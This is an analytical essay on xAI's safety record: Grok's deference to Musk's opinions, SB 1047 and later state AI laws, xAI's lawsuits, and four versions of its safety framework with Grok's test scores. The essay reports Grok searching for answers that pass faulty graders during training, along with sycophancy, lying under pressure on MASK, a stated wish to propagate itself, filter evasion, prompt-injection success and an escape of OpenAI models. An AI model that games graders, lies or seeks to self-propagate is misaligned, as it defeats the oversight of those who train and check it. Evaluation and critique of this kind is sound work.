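Grok also had a bad habit that summer of searching for Musk's opinion on some controversial questions before giving its own, and at times it answered as if it were Musk. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this was against the company's wishes, and that xAI eventually had to instruct Grok not to check what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on such topics. Grok may well have learned without being told that its owner's views were a safe guide. But Musk's opinion on immigration, for example, is evidence only of what he thinks. By the standard he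 set for xAI, relying on his views was a more basic failure than rudeness or bad taste, because Grok was looking for approval instead of facts.

Musk himself described another failure at the Tesla owners' event in October 2026. He had been reading Grok's reasoning from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a program scores the model's answers. Some questions were vague or had no single right answer, and sometimes the answer key was wrong. When the program marked a correct answer wrong, Grok would start looking for whatever answer would pass. According to Phoenix, Musk compared this to a person answering with a gun to their head. He worried that a superintelligence might one day take revenge for such treatment, and he agreed with Anthropic that developers should treat AI well.

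By Musk's own theory, penalising an AI for telling the truth makes it dangerous, and xAI was doing this to Grok for reasons that had nothing to do with politics. Patel had warned him about the general problem in February, saying that developers who reward a model for appearing to solve a task can end up rewarding it for lying. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. The faulty answer keys are a more mundane case of the same problem, because Grok's rewards came from a scoring program that somebody had written incorrectly.

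Musk volunteered to an audience that his own company was training its AI to abandon correct answers. This counts in favour of his sincerity, because he would have had little reason to say so if he used truth-seeking only to attack his competitors.

### Political bias as a matter of survival

Musk thinks left-wing bias in chatbots could get everyone killed, whereas most people who complain about it think it is unfair or will sway elections. He told Patel that making an AI "politically correct" means making it say things it doesn't believe, and that this can drive it insane. On this view, how a chatbot discusses gender affects the risk of extinction. He was already warning about the danger at xAI's launch, two years before Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

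This theory explains how Musk can regard attacking a competitor's chatbot for its politics as safety work, and see an unfiltered Grok as the cautious choice. It also gives him little need to separate his political grievances from his fears about AI. That convenience is a reason to be wary of the theory, though it doesn't make it false. To support it, he would need evidence that political bias in particular makes a model dangerous, and neither HAL nor the experiment with insecure code provides it.

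His test of truth also works worst on the political questions where he most wants to use it. A successful flight shows that a rocket's designer was right, but no experiment will settle how many immigrants a country should admit, because people disagree about what they want as well as about the facts. A developer who tells a model to be "correct, not politically correct" still has to decide what it should say on such questions.

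The warning about lying also doesn't justify removing a chatbot's safeguards. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is withholding information, not lying or accepting a contradiction. HAL also withheld information, so anyone who took Musk's reading of the film literally would have to object to secrets as well as lies, and would end up with an AI that answered every question anyone asked.

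Malicious use is the theory's largest omission. An honest, accurate model would be more useful to someone planning a mass killing than one that made things up.

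## Musk's support for SB 1047, and how xAI has treated AI laws since

In August 2024, Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have offered some protection against people who misuse AI, which his idea of a truth-seeking AI does not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill that February to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. It split the AI industry. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Wiener likened the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*.

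xAI could comply with the pause letter of 2023 simply by being behind OpenAI. SB 1047 would have applied to xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model, so Musk's support for the bill is better evidence of what he would accept for his own company.

### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also counted any model made by training a covered model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the computing limits from 2027, but the cost limits would have changed only with inflation, which would have kept most start-ups and universities outside the bill's scope.

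The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the act would be a crime when committed by a person. The bill therefore covered loss of control as well as malicious use. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

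SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to be able to shut it down completely, including any training under way and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

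These duties would have covered much of the work inside a laboratory, where OpenAI's models broke out in 2026. SB 1047 would have required a developer in that position to already have security measures and an off switch. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report the escape to the state's attorney general, if the escape demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order compliance. From 2026, the state could also fine a developer, but only if its violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. A developer whose only violation was failing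 to complete its paperwork could face a court order but not these fines.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. For xAI, those companies would have been OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Musk's endorsement and Newsom's veto

On 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly voted, Musk wrote on X that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". He had made his famous remark about summoning the demon only ten years earlier, in 2014.

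OpenAI had come out against the bill the week before, arguing that the federal government should make such policy. Fortune (2024) also listed Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, among the opponents. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, opposed it too. Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Anthropic cautiously supported it after working to lighten its requirements.

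The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it might give the public false confidence. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Fortune, 2024).

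Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, became a safety adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023. The centre's lobbying arm was one of SB 1047's official sponsors, meaning it worked with the legislator behind the bill to promote it. This makes Musk's endorsement less surprising than it looked to reporters at the time, though it isn't public whether Hendrycks persuaded him.

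The endorsement counts in Musk's favour. Unlike the pause, SB 1047 would not have helped xAI catch up with OpenAI. Musk also broke with much of his industry, and with Andreessen, who was also backing Trump for president that year. He could easily have kept quiet, as many people in his position did. A cynic could point out that Musk said only that California should "probably" pass the bill, that he waited until it was nearly through, and that OpenAI, which he was suing, disliked it.

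### What xAI would have owed for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have been in force since that January.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the bill's computing limit. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for such work at the time, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, the training would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Even if this estimate is five times too high, the cost would still exceed the bill's $100 million limit. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, the bill would probably have covered it under the lower limits for further training.

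The exact duties depend on when training began, since work that started before 2025 might have escaped some of them. For a model whose training began after the law took effect, xAI's obligations would have looked like this:

| When | What xAI would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model and build the ability to shut it down; write a safety protocol, publish it with any necessary redactions and send it to the attorney general; put senior staff in charge of following it |
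| Before release in July 2025 | Test whether Grok 4 could cause or materially enable a critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them; add safeguards |
| Within 30 days of release, then every year | Send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an independent auditor, and publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions |
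| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| Until five years after withdrawing Grok 4 | Keep the full protocol, test records and audit reports |

The statement of compliance would probably have been the most uncomfortable document to sign, because it had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it. Based on the cost estimated above, the maximum fine would have been about $70 million for a first violation and $210 million for a later one.

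The bill Musk supported was aimed at catastrophes and would not have stopped xAI from making Grok offensive, so it would have had little effect on the scandals that made Grok notorious. When Grok called itself MechaHitler, in the same month that Grok 4 came out, this did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties, so xAI probably would not have had to report it.

### The European code and SB 1047's successors

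A year later xAI drew this distinction itself. The European Union had published a code of practice to help AI companies comply with its AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

On 31 July 2025 xAI said that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI code of practice. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the AI Act and the code "promotes AI safety", but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

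The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of the whole code, and separately mentions that xAI signed one chapter. Meta isn't on the list. xAI still has to meet the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but must show compliance by other means. By signing, xAI mostly chose how to prove that it obeys the law. It deserves some credit, because it could have signed nothing, but this was a much smaller commitment than supporting SB 1047.

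California and New York have since passed lighter versions of SB 1047. Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do about them) and to report serious incidents. It does not require audits or an off switch, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

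There is no public sign that Musk or xAI campaigned for or against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI published a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, which looks like an effort to comply. It has sued three states over other AI laws, but not over these two.

### The fight over training data

xAI's first suit was against California. In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom had signed AB 2013, under which developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the data they use to train generative AI. The summary has to cover twelve subjects, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it contained copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer had cleaned or altered it. The law applies to systems released since 2022.

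xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It set out its case in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to block the law while the case continued. The main argument is about property. A trade secret is valuable only while its owner can keep others from learning it. By forcing xAI to publish its data sources, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them, California would destroy that value without paying for it, and the US Constitution forbids the state to take property without compensation.

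xAI also argued that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary must be. It told the court that consumers care how a model performs, not what went into it, and that only competitors would benefit. As evidence of its openness it cited a model card, the document a company publishes with a model to report how it tested it, which covers political bias among other things.

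xAI also told the court in the motion that it began developing its own AI models in "March and April 2023", around the time Musk signed the pause letter. The letter allowed work on weaker models, but the timing is still awkward because it shows that xAI was already developing AI, not just registered in Nevada.

In early March 2026 the judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he thought xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which made it hard to find that it was likely to win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company needs to show more than a possibility to stop a law before trial.

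xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

### Colorado and Minnesota

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law that would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software rejecting applicants because of their race. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reported xAI's claim that building an AI model is an "expressive act" under the First Amendment. xAI also claimed that the law would force it to change Grok's training data and system prompts to suit the state.

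xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act draws on Musk's theory that AI is safer when it seeks the truth. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the company as accusing Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The company contrasts this with Grok, which it says follows evidence and reason "without regard to political correctness". On Musk's theory, such a law makes AI more dangerous. But the Colorado law dealt with decisions about particular people, and a company can stop its software from rejecting applicants by race without teaching it anything false.

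xAI made broader arguments too. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims that the law was vague, denied people equal protection, and burdened commerce between states by regulating companies outside Colorado.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate by race and sex, because they would have to treat people differently to avoid unequal results. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg linked the intervention to Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

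No judge ruled on these arguments. By 28 April a magistrate had granted both sides' request to suspend enforcement and given xAI 28 days to renew its challenge once Colorado adopted new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). On 14 May Colorado repealed and replaced the law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new version takes effect in January 2027. Mills (2026) wrote in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general was about to hold a hearing on detailed rules.

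Colorado replaced the law five weeks after xAI sued. Legislators had already postponed it once after failing to agree on changes, so the suit and the federal government's support probably sped up the replacement rather than caused it.

The third suit challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images of them. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts speech based on content and is too broad. On 4 September, a judge refused to suspend the law. The *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* entry in AI Challenge Watch, a lawyer's catalogue of such cases, attributes the refusal mainly to xAI having waited nearly three months to sue. The judge didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

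### Whether xAI follows a consistent line

xAI's record suggests a simple rule, under which it accepts laws against catastrophe and resists laws about content, copyright and bias. Musk backed SB 1047. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code and rejected the others, and none of its suits attacks a law written to prevent mass casualties.

Musk's companies had objected for years to being told what to say before xAI filed its lawsuits, so xAI didn't invent the objection to avoid AI regulation. When Musk endorsed SB 1047, X was already fighting a California law on content moderation disclosures, and it won on appeal shortly afterwards. It lost a similar case in New York in August 2026, when a judge found that the state could require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about moderation policies (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*).

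SB 1047 and AB 2013 also treat trade secrets differently. SB 1047 would have let a company black out trade secrets in its published protocol, as long as the attorney general could see the full text. xAI says AB 2013 has no such exception. A company could therefore sincerely support SB 1047 and sue over AB 2013.

But training data also affects the risk of catastrophe. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from an advocacy group that supports California, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this if it keeps its data secret. A high-level summary wouldn't prove that it had, because the summary needn't list individual papers, but it could reveal whether the developer had filtered its data at all. xAI claims its data-cleaning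 methods as trade secrets.

xAI's legal arguments are a bigger problem for the rule, because they would be just as useful against safety laws. If a state can't make a company publish facts about how it built a model, then SB 53 and the RAISE Act are in trouble, since both rely on compulsory publication. If building a model is an expressive act, then SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous one would have restricted expression. A court might still have upheld the ban, because preventing mass death is about as good a reason as a state can have, but California would have had to defend it under a much stricter test.

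The argument about commerce between states is also hard to reconcile with Musk's endorsement. In 2024 OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI, but Musk still supported California's bill. Two years later xAI argued in court that Colorado could not regulate developers outside the state, while Musk was allied with an administration that wanted federal policy to override state AI laws. Lawyers usually make every argument that might win, so these claims may not reflect Musk's considered view of regulation. But xAI could have sued on narrower grounds if it wanted to protect laws like SB 1047.

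xAI's opposition to Minnesota's ban is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047 only if he supported the bill solely to prevent catastrophes. But he said he supported it because governments should regulate AI as they regulate any product that could put the public at risk. Using software to undress people in photographs without their consent is malicious and harms them. xAI may be right that the ban covers too much, but by Musk's principle it should at least have proposed a narrower law.

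Commercial interest explains the record about as well as principle does. AB 2013 would expose xAI's data to competitors, Colorado's law would have made it answerable for discrimination, and Minnesota could fine it $500,000 for a single violation. The safety rules have burdened it much less. SB 1047 never took effect, the European chapter mostly concerns duties that xAI has anyway, and SB 53 requires documents that xAI's competitors also publish. Musk did take a risk in supporting SB 1047, since it could still have become law at that point. He doesn't appear to have supported SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although both would have burdened xAI less.

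## xAI's safety framework in four versions

xAI promised to write a safety framework well before any law required one. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other AI companies committed themselves to publishing the limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They were to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

xAI had a document ready in time for Paris, but it was a draft with the limits left blank. In it xAI promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the deadline of 10 May had passed without one, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project. The finished framework came out on 20 August, more than three months late and after the release of Grok 4. xAI revised it lightly on 30 December 2025 and rewrote most of it on 30 June 2026.

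METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes xAI's framework among the twelve compared in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many AI developers have published no such framework.

### A draft that covered no released model

The February draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". Judging by training dates xAI later published, it released no model that the draft covered before the August version replaced it. The dates are on a page about training data that xAI (2025) attached to the framework in December to comply with AB 2013, a California law it had sued to block the day before. According to the page, xAI began training Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 in about September 2024, before the draft. It began training Grok 4.1 in about May 2025, so the draft would have covered that model, but xAI released it in November, when the August version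 was already in force.

The draft contained ideas that xAI later dropped. It listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, each with a limit of "X%" and an example value for X. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves practical problems in a virus laboratory. Expert virologists score about 22 per cent on it, and xAI's example limit was 15 per cent. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within such limits.

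It also proposed to test Grok's preferences. Researchers can have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, work out from its choices how strongly it prefers each one, and check whether it favors outcomes that give it power. xAI suggested that Grok's preference for an outcome should tend to fall as the outcome gave it more power to force people to do things (a correlation below zero). Other limits would have covered a preference for spreading AIs like itself and resistance to having its values changed.

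These were the only tests in any of the four versions that dealt directly with an AI that wants to take over. They were new and xAI may have had good reasons to doubt them, but it dropped them in August without explanation. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that when testers asked Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints, it expressed a desire to modify itself, become more intelligent, propagate itself and explore the universe. Such an answer is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do, since it was trained on a great deal of science fiction. But xAI had once planned to set a limit on the wish to propagate, and it no longer had one when Grok gave this answer.

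| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | Current models | Current models | Current models |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None stated |
| Limit on lying under pressure | Blank, with 50% as an example | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | None stated |
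| Tests of whether the model wants power | Proposed | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Size of catastrophe in view | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | No figure |
| Manipulation as a main risk | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thieves that security should stop | Motivated non-state groups | Motivated non-state groups | Motivated non-state groups | Also insiders and state-backed groups |
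| Telling the authorities about an imminent threat | "Would immediately notify" | "May notify" | "May notify" | Will report where the law requires it |

Between February and August, xAI also weakened its promise to switch Grok off. In the February draft, xAI said it "would" temporarily shut a system down if leaving it running materially and unjustifiably raised the chance of a catastrophe, but from August onwards it said only that it "may" do so. The December changes mostly reflect California's SB 53, including the lower casualty threshold, which comes from the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

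### One answer in twenty

The August framework covered models that xAI was already selling, and it set two numerical limits. xAI (2025) would accept the risk of releasing a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in a test called MASK. xAI said in August and again in December that it planned to add more limits, but it never added any.

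The first number is about malicious use. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. xAI and outside experts also identified five steps at which a chatbot's help could matter: planning an attack, evading controls on supplies, obtaining a pathogen or chemical, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory work. A separate AI system, the filter, checks conversations for these subjects and blocks any it finds.

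Suppose that a model is right at the limit, and that each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer. A user would then have about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14) and about a 90 per cent chance in 45. At one question a minute, 45 attempts would take less than an hour.

Real attempts aren't independent. An average of 5 per cent can combine a few questions the model always answers with many it never answers, and someone who repeats a blocked question will usually get the same refusal. xAI may also notice a run of blocked questions and close the account. But people learn from refusals. They reword the question, split it into harmless-looking parts or copy a trick that worked for somebody else, so the fortieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

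A single answer also wouldn't be enough to build a weapon. On the same assumptions, someone who needed an answer at each of the five steps, and tried 14 times at each, would have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of getting all five. The limit is useful, but how useful depends on how well the model resists people who are trying to get around its safeguards, and xAI didn't say whether the 1 in 20 figure applied to them.

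### One lie in two

The second number, a score on the MASK benchmark, is xAI's only limit on loss of control. MASK, which stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, such as answering the press for a company with something to hide. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The first answer counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Dodging the question or having no settled belief doesn't count as lying, so either one improves the model's honesty score.

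A model that lies on 49 of 100 such questions passes. xAI seems to have taken the 50 per cent limit from its own draft, where it was only an example. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing the test, reported that language models lied 20 to 60 per cent of the time under pressure, so that limit would have ruled out only the worst of them.

MASK is a good test for a company whose owner warns against making AI lie, because it puts a model in much the same position as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the limit is far too lenient, since a model that lies 49 times in 100 would meet it. If lying can turn an AI against people, a model that lies that often should not be released.

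*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post from about two weeks after the framework came out, argued that the MASK test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the risk that an AI pursues goals of its own with disastrous results. This seems mostly right. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is being obedient, and an AI that was planning to escape might answer every question on MASK truthfully. Honesty matters for control, because people can't supervise a system well if they can't believe what it tells them. But a good score on MASK would be very weak evidence that they could keep control of it. xAI had not replied when the author reposted the piece in the newsletter AI Lab Watch a week later.

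Both of xAI's numerical limits measured how a finished product behaved. Neither was a capability threshold, which METR defines as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. Grok could become far better at designing viruses without crossing either limit, as long as it kept refusing to help.

xAI also left itself a way out. It wrote that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and gave the example of a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might share with trusted defenders. The example is sensible, but the wording isn't confined to cases like it.

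### How Grok scored

xAI published its first results on the same day as the August framework. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent, after xAI had added an instruction to be honest. Six days later xAI published a result that was far over the limit.

| Model | Date | Questions on which it lied | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
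| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9%, with different grading | No limit by then |

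Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) compares the model's 71.9 per cent with Grok 4's result but doesn't mention the limit. xAI suggested that the result was partly due to its safety training, which had taught the model to answer everything except requests with a clear intent to do something prohibited. The company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

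The argument has some merit, since a programming assistant has few occasions to lie to the press. But xAI wrote in the same document that customers could use the model for general chat. A programming assistant can also do damage by lying about its work, for instance by reporting that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. The framework's escape clause might have covered the release, but xAI didn't invoke it or explain why a limit it had set the week before no longer mattered.

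Grok 4 Fast failed in one of its two modes. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when the model reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it doesn't. Microsoft recommends switching reasoning on and telling the model to be honest.

Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, scoring 49 per cent when the limit was 50. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the model could easily score over 50 on another set of similar questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training the model to be honest reduced its lying, but it still lied more often than Grok 4. It was also more sycophantic. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Grok 4.1 went along with it 19 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the mode, compared with 7 per cent for Grok 4.

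xAI tested the biology and chemistry filter in the same document. The filter missed 3 per cent of direct questions about restricted biology and almost none about chemistry, which is within the limit of 1 in 20. When the testers added text designed to fool it, it missed 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry. Grok itself can still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these figures aren't the share of questions it would have answered. They do show that the filter was several times weaker against someone who was trying.

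xAI admitted to an earlier mistake in that card as well. It had presented its tests of harmful requests as covering six languages, but had run them only in English. Grok 4's nearly perfect record of refusals therefore said little about how it would respond in Russian or Arabic. Nobody seems to have forced xAI to disclose this, and it deserves credit for doing so.

Grok 4.20 lied much less often on a version of MASK modified by xAI. The company had begun to penalise deception during training, using another AI model as the judge, and thought Grok's improved ability to follow instructions might also have helped. Two other results, for which xAI had no limit, got worse. Attackers who planted instructions in the material Grok was working on succeeded 33 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent with Grok 4. When users in a test asked it to carry out fraud, cybercrime or harassment, it complied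 30 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent.

The latest score, 1.9 per cent for Grok 4.6, comes from a test that xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) calls "MASK-Rectified". xAI had changed the grading so that a model that is obviously playing a role no longer counts as lying. There is a good case for this, because lines spoken in an obvious role aren't sincere claims. But many situations that pressure a model to lie also give it a role, so the score depends heavily on what the grader counts as obvious. xAI didn't publish a score under the old rules, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the change in grading.

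Grok 4.6 did well in some of xAI's other tests. On an internal set of hacking problems, it complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful or ambiguous requests, compared with 23 to 36 per cent for competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison favours Grok to some degree, because xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, but the gap is large. It suggests that Grok's safeguards are not always weaker than its competitors', whatever the faults of xAI's framework.

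### The rewrite of June 2026

The fourth version is the most thorough about procedure, but it contains no numerical limit on any risk and names no benchmarks. xAI (2026) borrowed much of the framework's vocabulary from the safety chapter of the European code of practice, which the company had signed the year before.

Some of the changes are improvements. xAI added harmful manipulation, which means using a persuasive model to mislead many people, to its main risks. It promised a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The older versions aimed only to stop "a motivated non-state actor", which would exclude the intelligence services most likely to want a copy of Grok. xAI's security must now account for insiders and state-backed attackers.

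xAI also wrote that it will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The condition applies to development and use as well as release, so on paper it covers work inside the laboratory, where OpenAI's models broke out the following month. The sentence about benefits outweighing a bad test result is gone.

The June version refers to "risk tiers" and to whether a model has reached "a threshold", but doesn't specify either. Without published limits, xAI decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. An outsider could catch the problem with Grok Code Fast 1 by comparing two numbers, which nobody could do under the June version.

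In the Grok 4.6 card, published six weeks later, xAI wrote that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, and cited the June text as the document that defines them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the score of the expert virologists. If there is a threshold for that test, it must be higher than 67.4 per cent. xAI's example in the first draft was 15 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, because xAI ran the later test with its safeguards off and the draft is unclear about safeguards. A reader can't tell whether xAI's tolerance has risen, or by how much.

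Fixed numerical limits have drawbacks, because models quickly outgrow tests and a company with one number to meet may train its model to meet that number and little else. The MASK limit was so lax that its removal matters little. But xAI could have replaced it with a stricter limit or a better test, and it could have published the thresholds it says it uses.

### Losing control as "speculation"

In August 2025 xAI added a passage about loss of control that it kept in both later versions. The passage calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and gives the example of "speculation" that a superintelligent AI "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers and wreak havoc".

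Musk, xAI's owner, publicly forecast what the company's safety policy described as speculation. Five months before xAI first published those words, he told Ted Cruz that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of annihilation within ten years. Three weeks after the June version took effect, he told *The Economist* that humans would probably not be in control in ten years' time.

The two can be reconciled up to a point. xAI called the exact scenarios speculative, and a person can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Companies also write such documents with legal risk in mind, and few lawyers would let a client publish an estimate of the chance that its product will cause human extinction. But a person who believed Musk's figure would want the policy to treat loss of control as the main danger, however hard it was to describe. Most of the detail in xAI's policy is about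 malicious use, and in the June version xAI says that it "particularly focuses on the risks of malicious use and safeguard circumvention".

Musk's warnings have the opposite emphasis. It is much easier to count how often a model refuses questions about anthrax than to measure whether it would turn on its makers, which may partly explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Musk expects people to lose control of AI anyway and would rely on its character, above all its honesty. Honesty is the one trait for which xAI set a limit, and that limit allowed the model to lie almost half the time.

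xAI gives a further reason for not treating loss of control separately. Many of the scenarios, it points out, require an AI that is good at hacking, which xAI already tracks because criminals could misuse it. This was fairly reassuring in August 2025, when xAI reported that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. In the June 2026 version, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. It left the passage about speculation as it was, although one of the conditions that made escape seem remote was disappearing.

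### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most detailed outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, as in American universities.

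| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
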